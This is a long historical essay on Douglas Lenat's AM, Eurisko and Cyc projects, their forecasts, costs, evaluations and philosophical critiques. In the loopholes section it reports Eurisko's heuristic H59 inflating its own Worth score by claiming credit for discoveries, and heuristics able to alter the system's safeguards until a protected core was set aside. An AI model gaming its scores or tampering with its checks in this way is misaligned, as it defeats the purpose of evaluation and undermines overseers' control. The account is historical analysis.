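# Douglas Lenat's Cyc project and what it is taken to show about AI

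## From Eurisko to Cyc: why Lenat set out to write down common sense

Cyc is a computer program whose builders tried to give it common sense, meaning the things nearly everyone knows and so seldom writes down, such as that nobody can be in two places at once. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began it in 1984 at MCC, a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and continued it at his own company, Cycorp, until his death in 2023. Over four decades his staff entered facts and rules in formal logic, mostly by hand, to build a knowledge base from which a program can draw conclusions. It holds tens of millions of these facts and rules, called assertions.

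People in AI mostly cite Cyc as a cautionary tale. Some take it to show that AI researchers promise too much, others that nobody can write common sense down. The most common lesson now is that learning from data works better than hand-coding, since large language models (neural networks trained to predict text) picked up a good deal of common sense without anyone entering it as rules. Knowing why Lenat thought the job was necessary helps in judging these views.

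### Brittle programs

When Lenat started out, most AI research was on programs that reason by manipulating explicit symbols under hand-written rules, an approach later nicknamed GOFAI, or "good old-fashioned AI". Its commercial success was the expert system, a rule-based program for one narrow field, such as diagnosing infections. Expert systems could be impressive inside their field but fail absurdly on cases their builders had not foreseen, a weakness researchers called brittleness.

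*CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985), the article that laid out the plan for the project, gives a small example. A doctor building an expert system types in the rule that if the doctor asks a patient "do you have x?" and the patient says yes, the program should conclude that the patient has x. The rule fails when a patient mishears the question or when x is something people lie about, and the builder has to patch in an exception after each wrong diagnosis. The rule seemed sensible only because human readers already know what doctors, patients and interviews are. The program has none of that knowledge, so for it the rule just links one meaningless code, F083, to another, F002.

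### AM and Eurisko

Lenat came to this problem through his work on programs meant to make discoveries. The first was AM, the Automated Mathematician, his 1976 doctoral project at Stanford. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), a profile that draws on an interview with Lenat, describes how AM worked. Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory and several hundred heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success. One heuristic was to study the inverse of any interesting function, which led AM from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM got as far as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

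After about 200 discoveries, the share of its concepts that were any good fell from 62.5% to under 10%. It defined numbers that were both odd and even, and other things that don't exist.

Lenat had two explanations. The one that Lenat and Brown gave in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984) is that AM could not find new heuristics for the new fields it opened up, because its rules suited sets and it had moved into number theory. The less flattering one, from *EURISKO* (1983), is that AM was really searching a space of short programs in Lisp, the language Lenat had written it in, and Lisp is very close to mathematics. Randomly changing a two-line Lisp definition often gives another meaningful mathematical idea, but once AM's definitions had grown to half a page, random changes mostly gave junk. Lenat admitted that this made it look "much more like a fluke that AM worked."

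Outsiders disagreed about how well Lenat had handled this. Tom Dietterich, a machine learning researcher, called AM a methodological failure in an online posting, because nobody had run follow-up studies on why it succeeded and failed. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, agreed that AM's promise had come to nothing, but thought Lenat's attempts to explain its problems were novel in a field where researchers usually dropped a project after a few examples.

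Lenat tried to fix this problem with Eurisko, named from the Greek for "I discover". He conceived it in 1976 and spent about six years on it. Eurisko stored every concept as a record with labelled slots, including one called Worth that held a score from 0 to 1,000. In a space-war game, for instance, the concept EnergyGun started with a Worth of 500. In simulated battles, enough armour made a ship immune to energy guns, so ships that carried the guns lost and the score fell to 100.

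The new idea was to store heuristics as records too. Each had a Worth that helped determine which rule ran first, and heuristics could edit, copy or delete one another. In one episode Lenat traces, a heuristic labelled H12 had worked many times, so a second heuristic, for generalising whatever had worked many times, proposed a broader version. A third produced it by replacing AND with OR between the conditions in H12's relevance test. The new version passed its first relevance test much more often but was no more useful. Eurisko deleted it and generated several rules that would have prevented the mistake, including one that survived permanently, which was never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions.

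Lenat first had to break the heuristics into smaller pieces. In the early versions, each rule was a couple of huge blocks of Lisp code, and mutating them gave terrible results "time after time". Over the years he cut the average piece from 60 lines to three.

### The fleet tournaments

Eurisko became famous through Traveller, a science-fiction war game. In the game's Trillion Credit Squadron tournament, each player designed a fleet of up to 100 ships on a budget of a trillion credits. Each ship had about 50 parameters. The rules ran to well over a hundred pages and allowed a vast number of possible fleets, while the battles themselves needed little tactical skill.

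Lenat had never played the game. He typed 146 concepts from the rules into Eurisko and let it pit fleets against each other. After each simulated battle, the program compared the two fleets, formed general rules that would have favoured the winner, and tested them on recorded battles or new ones. One rule was that the right choice is nearly always close to an extreme but not at it. By the time Lenat wrote the work up, Eurisko had used about 1,300 hours of processor time on the game.

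Most entrants in 1981 brought about 20 big, agile ships with one enormous gun each. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, thickly armoured and covered in small missile weapons. In a typical first exchange the enemy sank 15 of Eurisko's ships and lost five of its own, leaving 81 against 15. The count then fell to 70 against 11, and a few rounds later the enemy had no ships left. Most opponents realised early that they would lose and resigned. Eurisko won the tournament, and won again in 1982 under changed rules with fast ships that had no armour. Lenat told Johnson that the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won again, so he stayed away.

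Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and Eurisko 40%. He read its results after every twelve hours or so of running, deleted heuristics he thought wrong and rewarded ones he liked. He wrote that the program came up with all the innovative designs, and that neither of them could have won alone. His account seems fair, but it is his own. The runner-up in the 1981 final, a human player working from the rulebook, had found a less extreme version of the same fleet, with heavy armour, few large weapons and low agility. But he had no equivalent of Lenat's tiny, very agile ship, which almost nothing could hit. Lenat pointed out that if he were losing he could leave that ship in front, repair the rest behind it and start the battle again, as often as he liked. The opponent did some calculations and surrendered.

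### Loopholes in the game and in the score

Lenat openly acknowledged that Eurisko had found loopholes and no real insight into naval warfare. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

The fleets' use of loopholes frustrated the people who wrote the tournament's rules, but not Lenat, whose goal was to win. Eurisko also gamed its own scoring system. AI safety researchers now call this specification gaming, which means satisfying the letter of a goal or score while defeating its purpose. They often use the term for rule exploits like the fleets as well. In Eurisko, an early machine-made heuristic, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but could not see what made it so good. Whenever a new conjecture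 with high Worth appeared, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers.

Blocking this was hard because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, including any safeguards in it. Lenat eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the system could not modify. A year later, Johnson was already describing H59 as a heuristic that "had learned how to cheat," though his version of the story had high-scoring concepts in place of conjectures.

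Eurisko revised its heuristics and occasionally improved its own Lisp code. Lenat also wanted it to rewrite the code that controlled its operation, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs." LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, therefore somewhat overstates what Eurisko did when it describes it as one of the first recursively self-improving systems.

For a long time nobody could check much of this, because Lenat never published the source code. After his death, enthusiasts found code for AM and Eurisko in an archive of old Stanford files. The page that announced the find, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, has a question mark after the word "Traveller" in its title. The find makes it hard to maintain that the programs never existed, but it does not confirm the H59 story, which still rests on Lenat's paper and the interview he gave. The tournament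 wins are better supported because they happened in public.

### Why knowledge had to come first

Eurisko lasted longer than AM but, by Lenat's later account, it also stopped making progress. There were already signs of this in 1983 in mathematics, where it had found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and in Traveller, where its list of things to try had eventually dwindled.

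By 1985, Lenat and colleagues were arguing that machine learning, automatic programming and language understanding had all failed to scale up because they lacked a broad base of knowledge about the world. When people's expert knowledge fails, they reasoned, people fall back on more general knowledge, and when that fails they look for analogies, often from distant subjects. A doctor who is stuck may think of the disease as an enemy army and try to contain it, which requires knowing something about armies. People learn in much the same way, by comparing a new thing to something they already know and noting the differences. So the more you know, the more you can learn, and a program that starts with almost no knowledge soon stops learning.

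It's a good argument, but AM and Eurisko don't prove it. In the 1983 paper Lenat had blamed AM's troubles mainly on how it represented concepts. He had even counted Eurisko's lack of common sense as an advantage in Traveller, because it left the program with few preconceptions about the rules. The same paper does say that machines could not yet match people as "sources for metaphor and analogy", which is an early form of his later view. But there is no follow-up experiment of the kind Dietterich asked for, which might have shown whether the problem was a shortage of knowledge or a bad representation.

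The argument also leaves open where the first large stock of knowledge should come from. Lenat and colleagues held that people had to enter it by hand, because the AI of 1985 could extract practically nothing from raw text. That premise was true, but it was about the technology of the time rather than about intelligence.

### The 1985 plan

The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) was a consortium of American firms, formed partly in response to Japan's large state programme in advanced computing. It could offer ten years of funding, which a university could not. Lenat and colleagues wrote that AI had long understood enough about representation and inference to do the job, but "no one has sat down and done it."

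Lenat and his colleagues planned to begin with a one-volume desk encyclopedia. They estimated that its 30,000 or so articles fell into about 400 kinds, where two articles are of the same kind if you can make one by copying and editing the other. Articles on lions and tigers are of the same kind, but articles on cheese and cheesemaking are not. A small team would encode one article of each kind very carefully. They would enter what the article stated, then what a reader had to know already to understand it, then what that knowledge presupposed, and so on down to primitive facts about everyday physics, economics and human motives.

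The first article they tried was on coke, the fuel. It said that coke is hard, gray and porous and that smelters use it to extract metals. It left out that half a piece of coke is still coke, that using a fuel generally consumes it, and that nobody would bother to make coke unless the product were worth more than the coal. The last of these surprised them, because it showed that common sense about industrial chemistry includes a fair amount of economics.

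Once the 400 kinds were done, 10 to 50 lightly trained "knowledge enterers" would add the remaining 99% between 1988 and 1993 by copying and editing existing entries. For example, they could adapt the entry for pewter to make one for Britannia metal. At one paragraph per person per day, this would take about 150 person-years, or thirty people working for five years. Products and more detailed knowledge would follow in the mid and late 1990s.

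Unusually for a research plan, it also specified what failure would look like.

| Goal | Response if it failed |
|---|---|
| One article of each of the 400 kinds, with about 10,000 frames (records of concepts) in the system | "Rethink the entire project" if this was not within reach after a few years |
| New common-sense frames per article fall from dozens to about 0.1, after the first few thousand articles | Better entry tools, closer checks on meaning, perhaps a new way to organise the knowledge |
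| A large staff of enterers works quickly and consistently | New ways to select, train and manage them; continued failure "could be fatal" |
| The whole encyclopedia within roughly a decade | Coming close would do; otherwise more staff, or let Cyc read some of the articles itself |

Most of the theory depends on the second row. If each new article always needs dozens of new common-sense concepts, the work never gets easier and hand entry cannot finish. If the number falls to one concept for every ten articles, common sense is finite in practice and a few dozen people can write most of it down. Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that the 0.1 figure was a guess, and added that a failure to converge would itself be an interesting finding about common sense.

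The last row includes Lenat's hope that, past a certain size, Cyc would learn faster by reading than by hand entry. He later called this priming the knowledge pump, and gave dates for when Cyc would reach that size, the break-even point.

### How Cyc works

In 1985 Cyc consisted of frames with slots, much like Eurisko. Its ontology, the system of categories and relations in which a knowledge base describes the world, ran from Anything at the top through Processes and Communicating down to things like Querying, and lower categories inherited what was true of higher ones. Cyc was meant to use this inheritance to repair the doctor's rule. The expert says only that an interview question is a kind of querying. Querying is a kind of communicating, and the frame for communicating includes the conditions that the listener must understand and the speaker must want to communicate. Frames for remembering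 add that the memory must be accurate. Negating each condition gives a list of exceptions that nobody had to think of for this rule in particular, such as a patient who misunderstood the question, didn't want to tell the truth or misremembered.

Frames are awkward for statements such as "either the butler or the cook did it". By 1990, when Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha published a midterm report on the project, Cyc had a fuller logical language, CycL, with "and", "or", "not", "all" and "some".

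Most of what people know has exceptions, so assertions in CycL usually hold only by default. "Birds usually fly" becomes something like this:

bird(x) and not abnormal(x) → flies(x)

If Cyc is given only the fact that Tweety is a bird, it infers that Tweety flies. If it is later given the fact that Tweety is a penguin, it compares the arguments for and against and withdraws the conclusion. Classical logic does not permit this, because a new premise can never invalidate an earlier conclusion.

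Another difficulty is that sensible statements can contradict each other, such as "there are no vampires" and "Dracula is a vampire." Around 1990, Cyc's builders began to divide the knowledge base into microtheories, sets of assertions that are consistent within one context. A microtheory for Stoker's novel can include Dracula while one for modern biology excludes vampires, so the knowledge base as a whole does not have to be consistent.

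An inference engine is a program that derives new conclusions from the assertions in a knowledge base. One general enough to handle anything CycL can express is too slow to be practical on a large base. Lenat and Guha therefore kept two versions of the knowledge. People read and write at what they called the epistemological level, in plain, uniform logic. The heuristic level beneath it stores the same content in whatever form is quickest to compute with, and has a special inference engine for each common pattern of reasoning. To find out whether a spaniel is an animal, for example, one engine follows links up the tree of categories instead of proving theorems. Cyc had about twenty such engines at that stage and, by Lenat's later count, eventually more than 1,100.

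The example Lenat liked best came from John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI. It has two sentences: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader takes it that Wellington had heard the news, though neither sentence mentions it. Lenat and colleagues listed what a program would need in order to reach the same conclusion, roughly as follows:

1. People react to an event only if they are aware of it and have some interest in it. Wellington reacted, so he was aware of it.
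2. To be aware of an event you must be alive, and must either witness it or hear of it. So Wellington outlived Napoleon.
3. Nobody can be in two places at once. If Wellington was in England he did not see the death, and must have heard of it.
4. News of famous people's deaths travels, especially to other important people of the time and to those with close ties to the dead, and bitter enemies count as close. European countries were in regular contact. So it is no surprise that word reached him.

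The fourth step is a default that may not hold if the story changes slightly. If Napoleon's barber had died that day, we wouldn't expect Wellington to know. If someone asks why news of the famous travels, the program has to go a level deeper, to a chain of people who each pass the story on because listeners are curious and tellers like to seem important. Below that, Lenat and colleagues sketched a tree of human goals with self-preservation, preservation of the species and emotional well-being at the top. Cyc was supposed to go down a level only when it couldn't find an answer at the shallower one.

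All of this explains how the news reached Wellington, but they did not try to derive why a man would be sad at the death of his bitter enemy.

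## The view that Cyc is a record of broken forecasts

Lenat gave dates by which he expected Cyc to produce results, and he kept giving new ones for decades. Nearly all of them passed without the result he had forecast. Some of these forecasts appear in his own books and articles, several written with Guha. Others appear in magazine interviews, where the reporters may have made them sound firmer than he did.

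| Year | What Lenat expected or claimed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | By about 2000, nobody would think of having a computer without Cyc on it | Cyc never became a product for ordinary computers |
| 1990 | Reading would largely replace hand entry by about 1995 | In 2023 staff still checked each new rule by hand |
| 1995 | Cyc would start learning by reading and by making discoveries within about ten years | It had not done so by 2025 |
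| 1997–98 | A generally intelligent machine by 2020 or 2025 | Cyc did not become one |
| 2001 | Ten million assertions in 2002, 100 million by 2007, and all that humanity knows by 2011 | About 30 million by the early 2020s |
| 2016 | Cyc was more or less done | Commercial work followed, but no learning without human help |

The 2016 entry is a claim of success rather than a forecast. In an interview for MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said that a new company, Lucid, was selling Cyc partly because of "the doneness of Cyc". He said that most of what remained to be added was specialist knowledge in fields such as finance and oncology.

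Lenat's forecast of Cyc's size is a bigger problem for him than his missed dates, because software projects often run late and the people running them can still be right about what the project needs. In 1991 he expected Cyc to reach the break-even point, when reading would overtake hand entry, at about 10 million facts. By 2015 it had about 15 million, but people were still entering facts by hand, and he described Cyc as 95% of the way there.

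Lenat's defenders could fairly answer that the two counts don't measure the same thing. *Unofficial Cyc FAQ Version 2.0* (Whitten, 1996), dated 1995, gave the size as 400,000 "significant assertions", while Lenat (1995) gave about a million. The builders had also shrunk the knowledge base to a quarter of its size in the early 1990s by removing redundancies. But this is a weak defence, because nobody can use a unit that keeps changing to tell whether a forecast came true.

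By the mid-1990s, some of the team no longer accepted the question of when Cyc would be completed. Whitten reported that they thought it was like asking when a person would be finished.

### What it cost

The usual totals for the whole project are about 30 million assertions, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work. They come from Yuxi Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), a history openly hostile to the project. Liu compiled the figures from four decades of papers, talks and press interviews. Almost all of them came from Lenat or Cycorp, and no audited accounts are public, so the totals are best read as self-reported.

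They fit the earlier figures reasonably well. Copeland (1997) put the initial budget at $50 million. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) reported $60 million, 600 person-years and 1.5 million assertions after 18 years. Both sets of totals work out to about $100,000 per person-year. The average cost of an assertion fell from about $40 for those added by 2002 to about $5 for those added later.

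This could mean that the knowledge pump was starting to work, with each new fact easier to add because of the ones before it. Another possible explanation is that the later assertions were simpler. Lenat estimated that one common-sense rule took about 80 minutes, including the time to get it from a person and debug it. On a terrorism database that Cycorp built between 2004 and 2008, a lightly trained specialist filling in forms could enter up to 100 assertions an hour, most of them facts such as the year a group was founded. I think simpler assertions account for most of the fall, although nobody outside the company can separate the two effects.

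The totals weaken one common excuse for a failed forecast, which is lack of money. In 1985 Lenat and colleagues allowed about 150 person-years for the main stage of encoding the encyclopedia, and the project eventually got more than ten times that. Not all of it went into common sense, though. In 2005 Lenat said that perhaps half of Cycorp's funding moved the company in the direction it needed to go, and that the rest was for work it took on because the money was available.

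### Pratt's visit and two competitions

In 1994, a year before reading was due to replace hand entry, the Stanford computer scientist Vaughan Pratt had a short session with Cyc. Its builders showed him, among other things, a translation of "A girl is on a white lounge chair" into CycL, and he tested what it knew. Hal Finney (2001), who summarised Pratt's report for a mailing list, wrote that Cyc was good at combining facts and spotting inconsistencies where somebody had entered the relevant concepts. Elsewhere its knowledge was very patchy. It included the relative sizes of the planets but not their actual sizes, and the fact that the earth has an atmosphere but not that the sky is blue.

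When knowledge is entered by hand, one missing link can make several correct entries useless, as Cyc's gaps around food show. Cyc had the rule that lack of food causes hunger and the fact that people can die of starvation. But nobody had entered a connection between hunger and starvation, so the inference engine couldn't conclude that a person without food might die. Pratt was still using the example eight years later, when he told Stanford Magazine that Cyc had the fact that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that "you die without food."

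Pratt had brought a long list of questions but didn't ask most of them because they were so clearly beyond Cyc. Stoffer (2000), a student essay on Cyc, gives some examples. One was to work out the height difference between Tom and Harry from the differences between Tom and Dick and between Dick and Harry. Another was whether Tom could be taller than himself.

Pratt conceded at the end of his report that he had set his expectations too high. Finney thought this was a polite way of telling Lenat to stop making claims he couldn't back up. By 2002 Pratt was blaming the premise of the project, and said researchers should work on machines' ability to reason instead of stuffing them with knowledge. Lenat put this down to "physics envy", the hope that somebody would find an equation for thought short enough to print on a T-shirt. He said his approach was the only way until somebody found one.

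We can't learn much from one short session in 1994 about a system that later grew perhaps sixtyfold. I'm more bothered by Finney's other observation, that he could find no sign that Cyc's builders had invited Pratt or anyone else back a few years later to see how much it had improved.

In a July 1998 competition, the Pentagon gave Cyc and a dozen other AI systems 300 pages of difficult material to encode, then asked them a series of strategic questions. According to the company, Cyc scored better than all the others put together. Another poster on the mailing list took this as strong evidence that Cyc was well ahead of its rivals, provided that the organisers had run the test in good faith. Finney thought the result was consistent with what Pratt had seen, because the test seemed to reward what Cyc's trainers had practised for years, encoding a body of material and then querying it. Common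 sense is mostly about questions for which nobody has prepared the material. Finney also wrote that even if Cyc was ahead of its rivals, what mattered was whether it had got far enough to be useful.

Project Halo was a similar test with a published account. Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, hoped to build a computer tutor for science, and in 2003 he paid Cycorp $0.7 million towards this. Cycorp and two other teams each encoded 70 pages of an advanced high-school chemistry syllabus, and their systems then answered exam questions they had not seen before. In a joint article in 2004, the organisers and team members reported that all three systems performed at about the level of the median human candidate. The other teams had nothing like Cyc's store of common sense, yet it gave Cycorp no obvious advantage, though chemistry exams don't require much common sense.

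### Cycorp's customers

Cycorp became an independent company in January 1995, as the money from MCC was running out. For its first fifteen years or so, the American government provided about half of its income, much of it from military and intelligence agencies. Companies provided the rest, mostly for software that let staff search several databases with one query.

Lenat also tried to recruit the public. In his 2001 forecast, he assumed that volunteers on the internet would take over much of the data entry, and OpenCyc, a free, reduced version of Cyc, was meant to get them started. Cycorp had already put the core of its ontology on the web in 1996 (Porter 1996). The first OpenCyc was to have about 60,000 assertions. The last one, released in 2012, had about two million, most of which only placed things in categories. The volunteers never came, and Cycorp withdrew OpenCyc in 2017, saying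 that people were mistaking it for the whole of Cyc. A version for researchers followed around 2019. Some of OpenCyc's contents survive in Northwestern University's *OpenCyc Flat Files*, which a research group there extracted for its own use.

The best-documented commercial system is the one Cycorp built with the Cleveland Clinic, starting in 2007, to find patients for heart research. A doctor types a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window". Cyc picks out pieces of the request that it can express in CycL, and the doctor clicks on the ones that match what they meant. Cyc combines these into a formal query, runs it on the clinic's database, and returns the patients with the reasoning behind each match.

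Lenat said in 2019 that this had needed about 120,000 new assertions, or 0.5% of the knowledge base, and that 95% of the assertions Cyc used in answering were already there. If that's right, it is the best evidence that general knowledge saved work on a specialist job, the benefit promised in the 1985 plan. But the figures are Lenat's own, and they don't show how well a purpose-built system with no common sense would have done.

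Banks were interested too. MIT Technology Review described a trial in which Cyc flagged a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. This is a good example of useful common-sense reasoning, and surprisingly few like it have been published.

Anonymous posts by people who said they had worked at Cycorp describe programmers writing special-purpose code late at night to make a demonstration work, and Lenat then mistaking the result for general reasoning. Nobody has verified these posts. If they are accurate, they would help explain how Lenat could sincerely keep making the same forecast.

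Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) was still promoting "tens of millions of rules" as an alternative to machine learning. The company continued after Lenat's death and was still advertising its services in 2025. Liu wrote to ask Cycorp about its size, its leadership and any results on public benchmarks, but got no reply.

### Unproven or disproved?

Cyc's defenders can point out that Cycorp is one of very few AI companies founded in the mid-1990s that still exist. Lenat said that it had been profitable from the start and had never taken on debt. Defenders can also say that he was unusually honest at the beginning, since the 1985 plan set out what would count as failure. And because Cycorp keeps most of its work secret, critics can't show that Cyc lacks the abilities he claimed for it.

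The fullest treatment of that last point comes from Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who works on common-sense reasoning, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, both of whom wanted symbolic AI to succeed. They wrote in 2015 that nobody had published a systematic evaluation of what Cyc contained or could do. Some organisations had evaluated it but kept the results private.

Davis (2016), in *Evaluating CYC*, explained why an outsider would struggle to do better. A translation program can be judged on its translations, but Cyc has no particular task. Checking whether its assertions are true wouldn't help much, because people wrote them by hand and nearly all are presumably true. It would be more useful to measure how much common sense Cyc is missing, but nobody has a list of common sense to check it against. Cyc is also hard for a newcomer to use, so any serious test would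 need the company's help.

Davis wrote that anyone who is asked what interesting thing people have done with Cyc "is largely at a loss for an answer." He suggested that Cycorp publish a good set of worked examples, including variations that showed why Cyc didn't go wrong, and let four or five outside experts examine it over a couple of years. He was happy to let the company choose its own showpiece.

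He accepted that the customers must be reasonably satisfied, since they had paid the bills for 30 years. But we'd need to know what they were paying for, because a firm can profit from database integration and expert systems without getting any closer to general intelligence. The profits are therefore weak evidence about whether the forecasts were right.

The failure conditions in the 1985 plan count in Lenat's favour only if somebody later checked them. In 2016, Davis was still asking whether the 400 encyclopedia articles remained a goal and whether Cyc was anywhere near reaching it.

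Cycorp's secrecy leaves Cyc's abilities partly unknown. But the company had good reason to publicise impressive results, and did publicise the Pentagon one, so the fact that it publicised so few others in three decades counts somewhat against Cyc.

A little direct evidence also comes from CycIC, a set of test questions generated with Cycorp's system to measure common sense in other AI programs. Davis (2020), in *Question templates in the CycIC training set*, examined the questions for what they revealed about Cyc itself. He found that many came from a single template, including 247 about whether something would be damaged when it hit concrete. He concluded that Cyc had a huge taxonomy of things with properties and "a random collection of inference techniques." That is a real achievement, but it falls far short of what Lenat had forecast.

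### What this says about other forecasts

Lenat was a respected researcher with plenty of money. He said that general intelligence was about 25 years away, and his project never came close. People cite this as a reason to discount what AI researchers say about timelines today.

I think Cyc's broken forecasts are weak evidence of how often AI forecasts fail. Davis quotes the machine learning researcher Pedro Domingos calling Cyc "the most notorious failure in the history of AI", but Cyc is notorious because it was large and long-running and it failed, which makes it a poor sample. A better sample would be a list of forecasts drawn up by someone who didn't yet know which had come true. The forecasts in the table above also aren't independent. They come from one man and one project, and most depend on the assumption that enough hand entry would lead to learning by reading. Once that assumption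 failed, the forecasts that depended on it were bound to fail too.

That assumption also limits what we can infer from the failure about other people's forecasts. Lenat was forecasting what hand-coded knowledge would do. If someone expects general intelligence soon because of progress in neural networks, Cyc's failure gives little reason to doubt their argument, though that argument might be flawed for other reasons.

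A sceptic can reply that every generation of AI researchers has had a new method and a good account of why the old one failed. That's fair, and I think the part of the lesson that concerns the forecasters still applies. Lenat was forecasting the success of his own project while raising money for it, and he had given his career to it. Today's AI companies are in much the same position when they forecast their own products. It makes sense to discount their forecasts for that reason, but we can't tell from one case by how much.

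Lenat was too optimistic about his own method, but he also made forecasts about other methods that were too pessimistic, and these are rarely mentioned. In his 1995 article he compared two sentences in which the police arrest the demonstrators, one because "they" feared violence and the other because "they" advocated it. He wrote that statistics could not settle who "they" were. Large language models, which learn from the statistics of text, now routinely resolve such cases. In 2016 he was still saying that progress in deep learning would be flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. Anyone who concluded from Cyc that year that AI always arrives later than the experts expect would have been badly wrong about the next few years.

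The date Lenat gave in the late 1990s turned out to be roughly right, though his reasons for it were wrong. By the early 2020s, machines could read, hold a conversation and answer questions on almost any subject, which is much of what he had said Cyc would do.

I'd most like to have seen a follow-up to a less famous forecast, the prediction in the 1985 plan that each new encyclopedia article would need fewer and fewer new common-sense concepts. Cyc's builders could have counted the new concepts as they went along. If they had published a graph of the counts in 1990, outsiders could have used it to judge whether the project was on course better than they could from any of the predicted dates.

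## The view that common sense cannot be written down as explicit statements

While Cyc was still more or less on schedule, several philosophers and computer scientists argued that nobody can write common sense down as explicit statements. That would be a more damaging explanation for the dates Lenat later missed than the other one, that he may only have underestimated the size of the job.

The claim that common sense cannot be written down as explicit statements could mean three things. Much of common sense may not consist of statements at all. It may consist of statements, but far too many for people to enter. Or people could enter enough of them, but no program could reason with them well or quickly enough to be useful. Cyc's overall failure fits all three about equally well, so to choose between them we have to look at what specifically went wrong.

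*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* is the fullest account of the theory behind Cyc. Lenat wrote it with Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, in 1987 and expanded it in 1991. Its Knowledge Principle is that a program does a complex task well mainly because of its specific knowledge of that task. Its Breadth Hypothesis renames the 1985 argument about general knowledge and analogies. Lenat and Feigenbaum also held that intelligence needs no undiscovered method of reasoning, because reasoning strategies are just more knowledge.

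Their best evidence was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules. For one compound, the general limits of three-dimensional space allowed 42,867,912 structures. Rules about chemical bonds cut this to 14,715,814, and two more sources of chemical knowledge cut it to about a million. Adding rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements left a single candidate.

### Skills and bodies

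Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, had criticised symbolic AI since 1965. Dreyfus (1992) criticised Cyc in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, after a television series that contrasted his views with Lenat's and in which he felt he had come across as ill-informed. Lenat had given his project a 60% chance of success. Dreyfus admitted that nobody had proved symbolic AI impossible, but he thought Lenat's project was doomed because most of what we call common sense is know-how, which is a skill rather than a stock of facts.

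Beginners at chess follow rules about material and control of the centre, while a grandmaster just sees the move. Feigenbaum argued that people who once learned a rule for tying their shoelaces must still be following it unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that, by the same logic, people who learned to cycle with training wheels must still be using invisible ones.

That's a good reply to Feigenbaum, but it doesn't show that statements can't describe a skill. An observer can describe what a cyclist does even if the cyclist never consults the description.

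Dreyfus took an example from Pierre Bourdieu's work on societies where gift exchange is important. A return gift has to come later and be different, because handing back an identical object at once amounts to a refusal. People who grew up with the custom follow it without consulting rules. They can also invent a new kind of gift, or a new occasion for one, which others afterwards recognise as right. Dreyfus argued that a database without this skill could not make sense of a story about such an invention.

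Lenat and Feigenbaum's general answer to objections like this was that Cyc only needed descriptions of people feeling, moving and giving presents, in enough detail to follow what they were doing. It didn't have to do these things itself. This seems fair as far as it goes, since many people who could never climb a mountain enjoy stories about mountaineering. Bourdieu also put a good part of the gift rule into one sentence. But his sentence leaves out how much later the return gift should come and how different it should be, and judging that takes skill.

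Dreyfus (1998), in *Lecture by Professor Hubert Dreyfus Presented at UH 1/27/98*, attacked a simpler rule, that someone who already has a thing of some kind won't want another as a present. The rule is false for dollar bills, marbles and cookies. But these exceptions have exceptions too, since a child can have too many marbles or a cookie so big that one is enough, though the Cookie Monster would still want another. Dreyfus stated all of these without difficulty, so the example supports the view that there is too much common sense to enter. To support the view that common sense doesn't consist of statements, he needed an example of something that people reliably get right but can't put into words even afterwards. The timing of a gift may be an example, but he didn't show that it is.

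Dreyfus also thought that common sense depends on having a body. Lenat and Feigenbaum had used the sentences "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it" to show how much a reader has to know, since "it" means the dog here but would mean the window if the second sentence were "She smashed it." Dreyfus thought readers work out what "it" means by imagining what they would want in Mary's place and how they would get closer to something behind glass.

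The television programme presented Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, as a counterexample to Dreyfus's view. She had been blind from birth and could not use her hands to read braille, but had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus pointed out that she still had a body, feelings and a lot of practice talking to people. He was right, so her case doesn't settle much. Language models are a better test, because they have no bodies and routinely resolve such sentences. They count against his claim that common sense requires a body, but not against his claim that it can't be written down as rules, since nobody wrote their common sense down.

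### Finding the relevant fact

Dreyfus had another argument that applies even if all of common sense can be written down as statements. When people walk into a familiar kind of room, they ignore the dust and don't think about the windows unless it is hot. A program with millions of facts has to work out which of them matter, and the more facts it has, the longer that takes. But the more people know about a situation, the more easily the relevant things seem to come to mind.

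Lenat agreed that search slows down as a knowledge base grows, often explosively. He proposed adding knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus replied that this would only add more facts to search through and could make matters worse.

This is wrong as a general claim, because in Dendral each addition made the search smaller. But Dendral's builders had already limited it to chemistry. Cyc's inference engines had to select from facts about chemistry, birthdays and wars, and Lenat and Feigenbaum put that problem off. They proposed to wait until Cyc was finding distant analogies slowly, then study what people knew that let them skip most of the search, and add that knowledge to Cyc. They thought the real nature of the problem would become clear only in a very large knowledge base. They may have been right, but this meant they would face one of the most serious difficulties only after spending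 most of the money.

By 2007, Cyc's builders had noticed that the system ran faster with its most general inference engine switched off. In 2010 they switched the engine off permanently, as Lenat and Gary Marcus recounted in 2023. Cyc could then no longer draw conclusions that only this engine could reach, even though it still held the statements they followed from. This is the clearest sign in Cyc's history that people can express knowledge that a program can't use.

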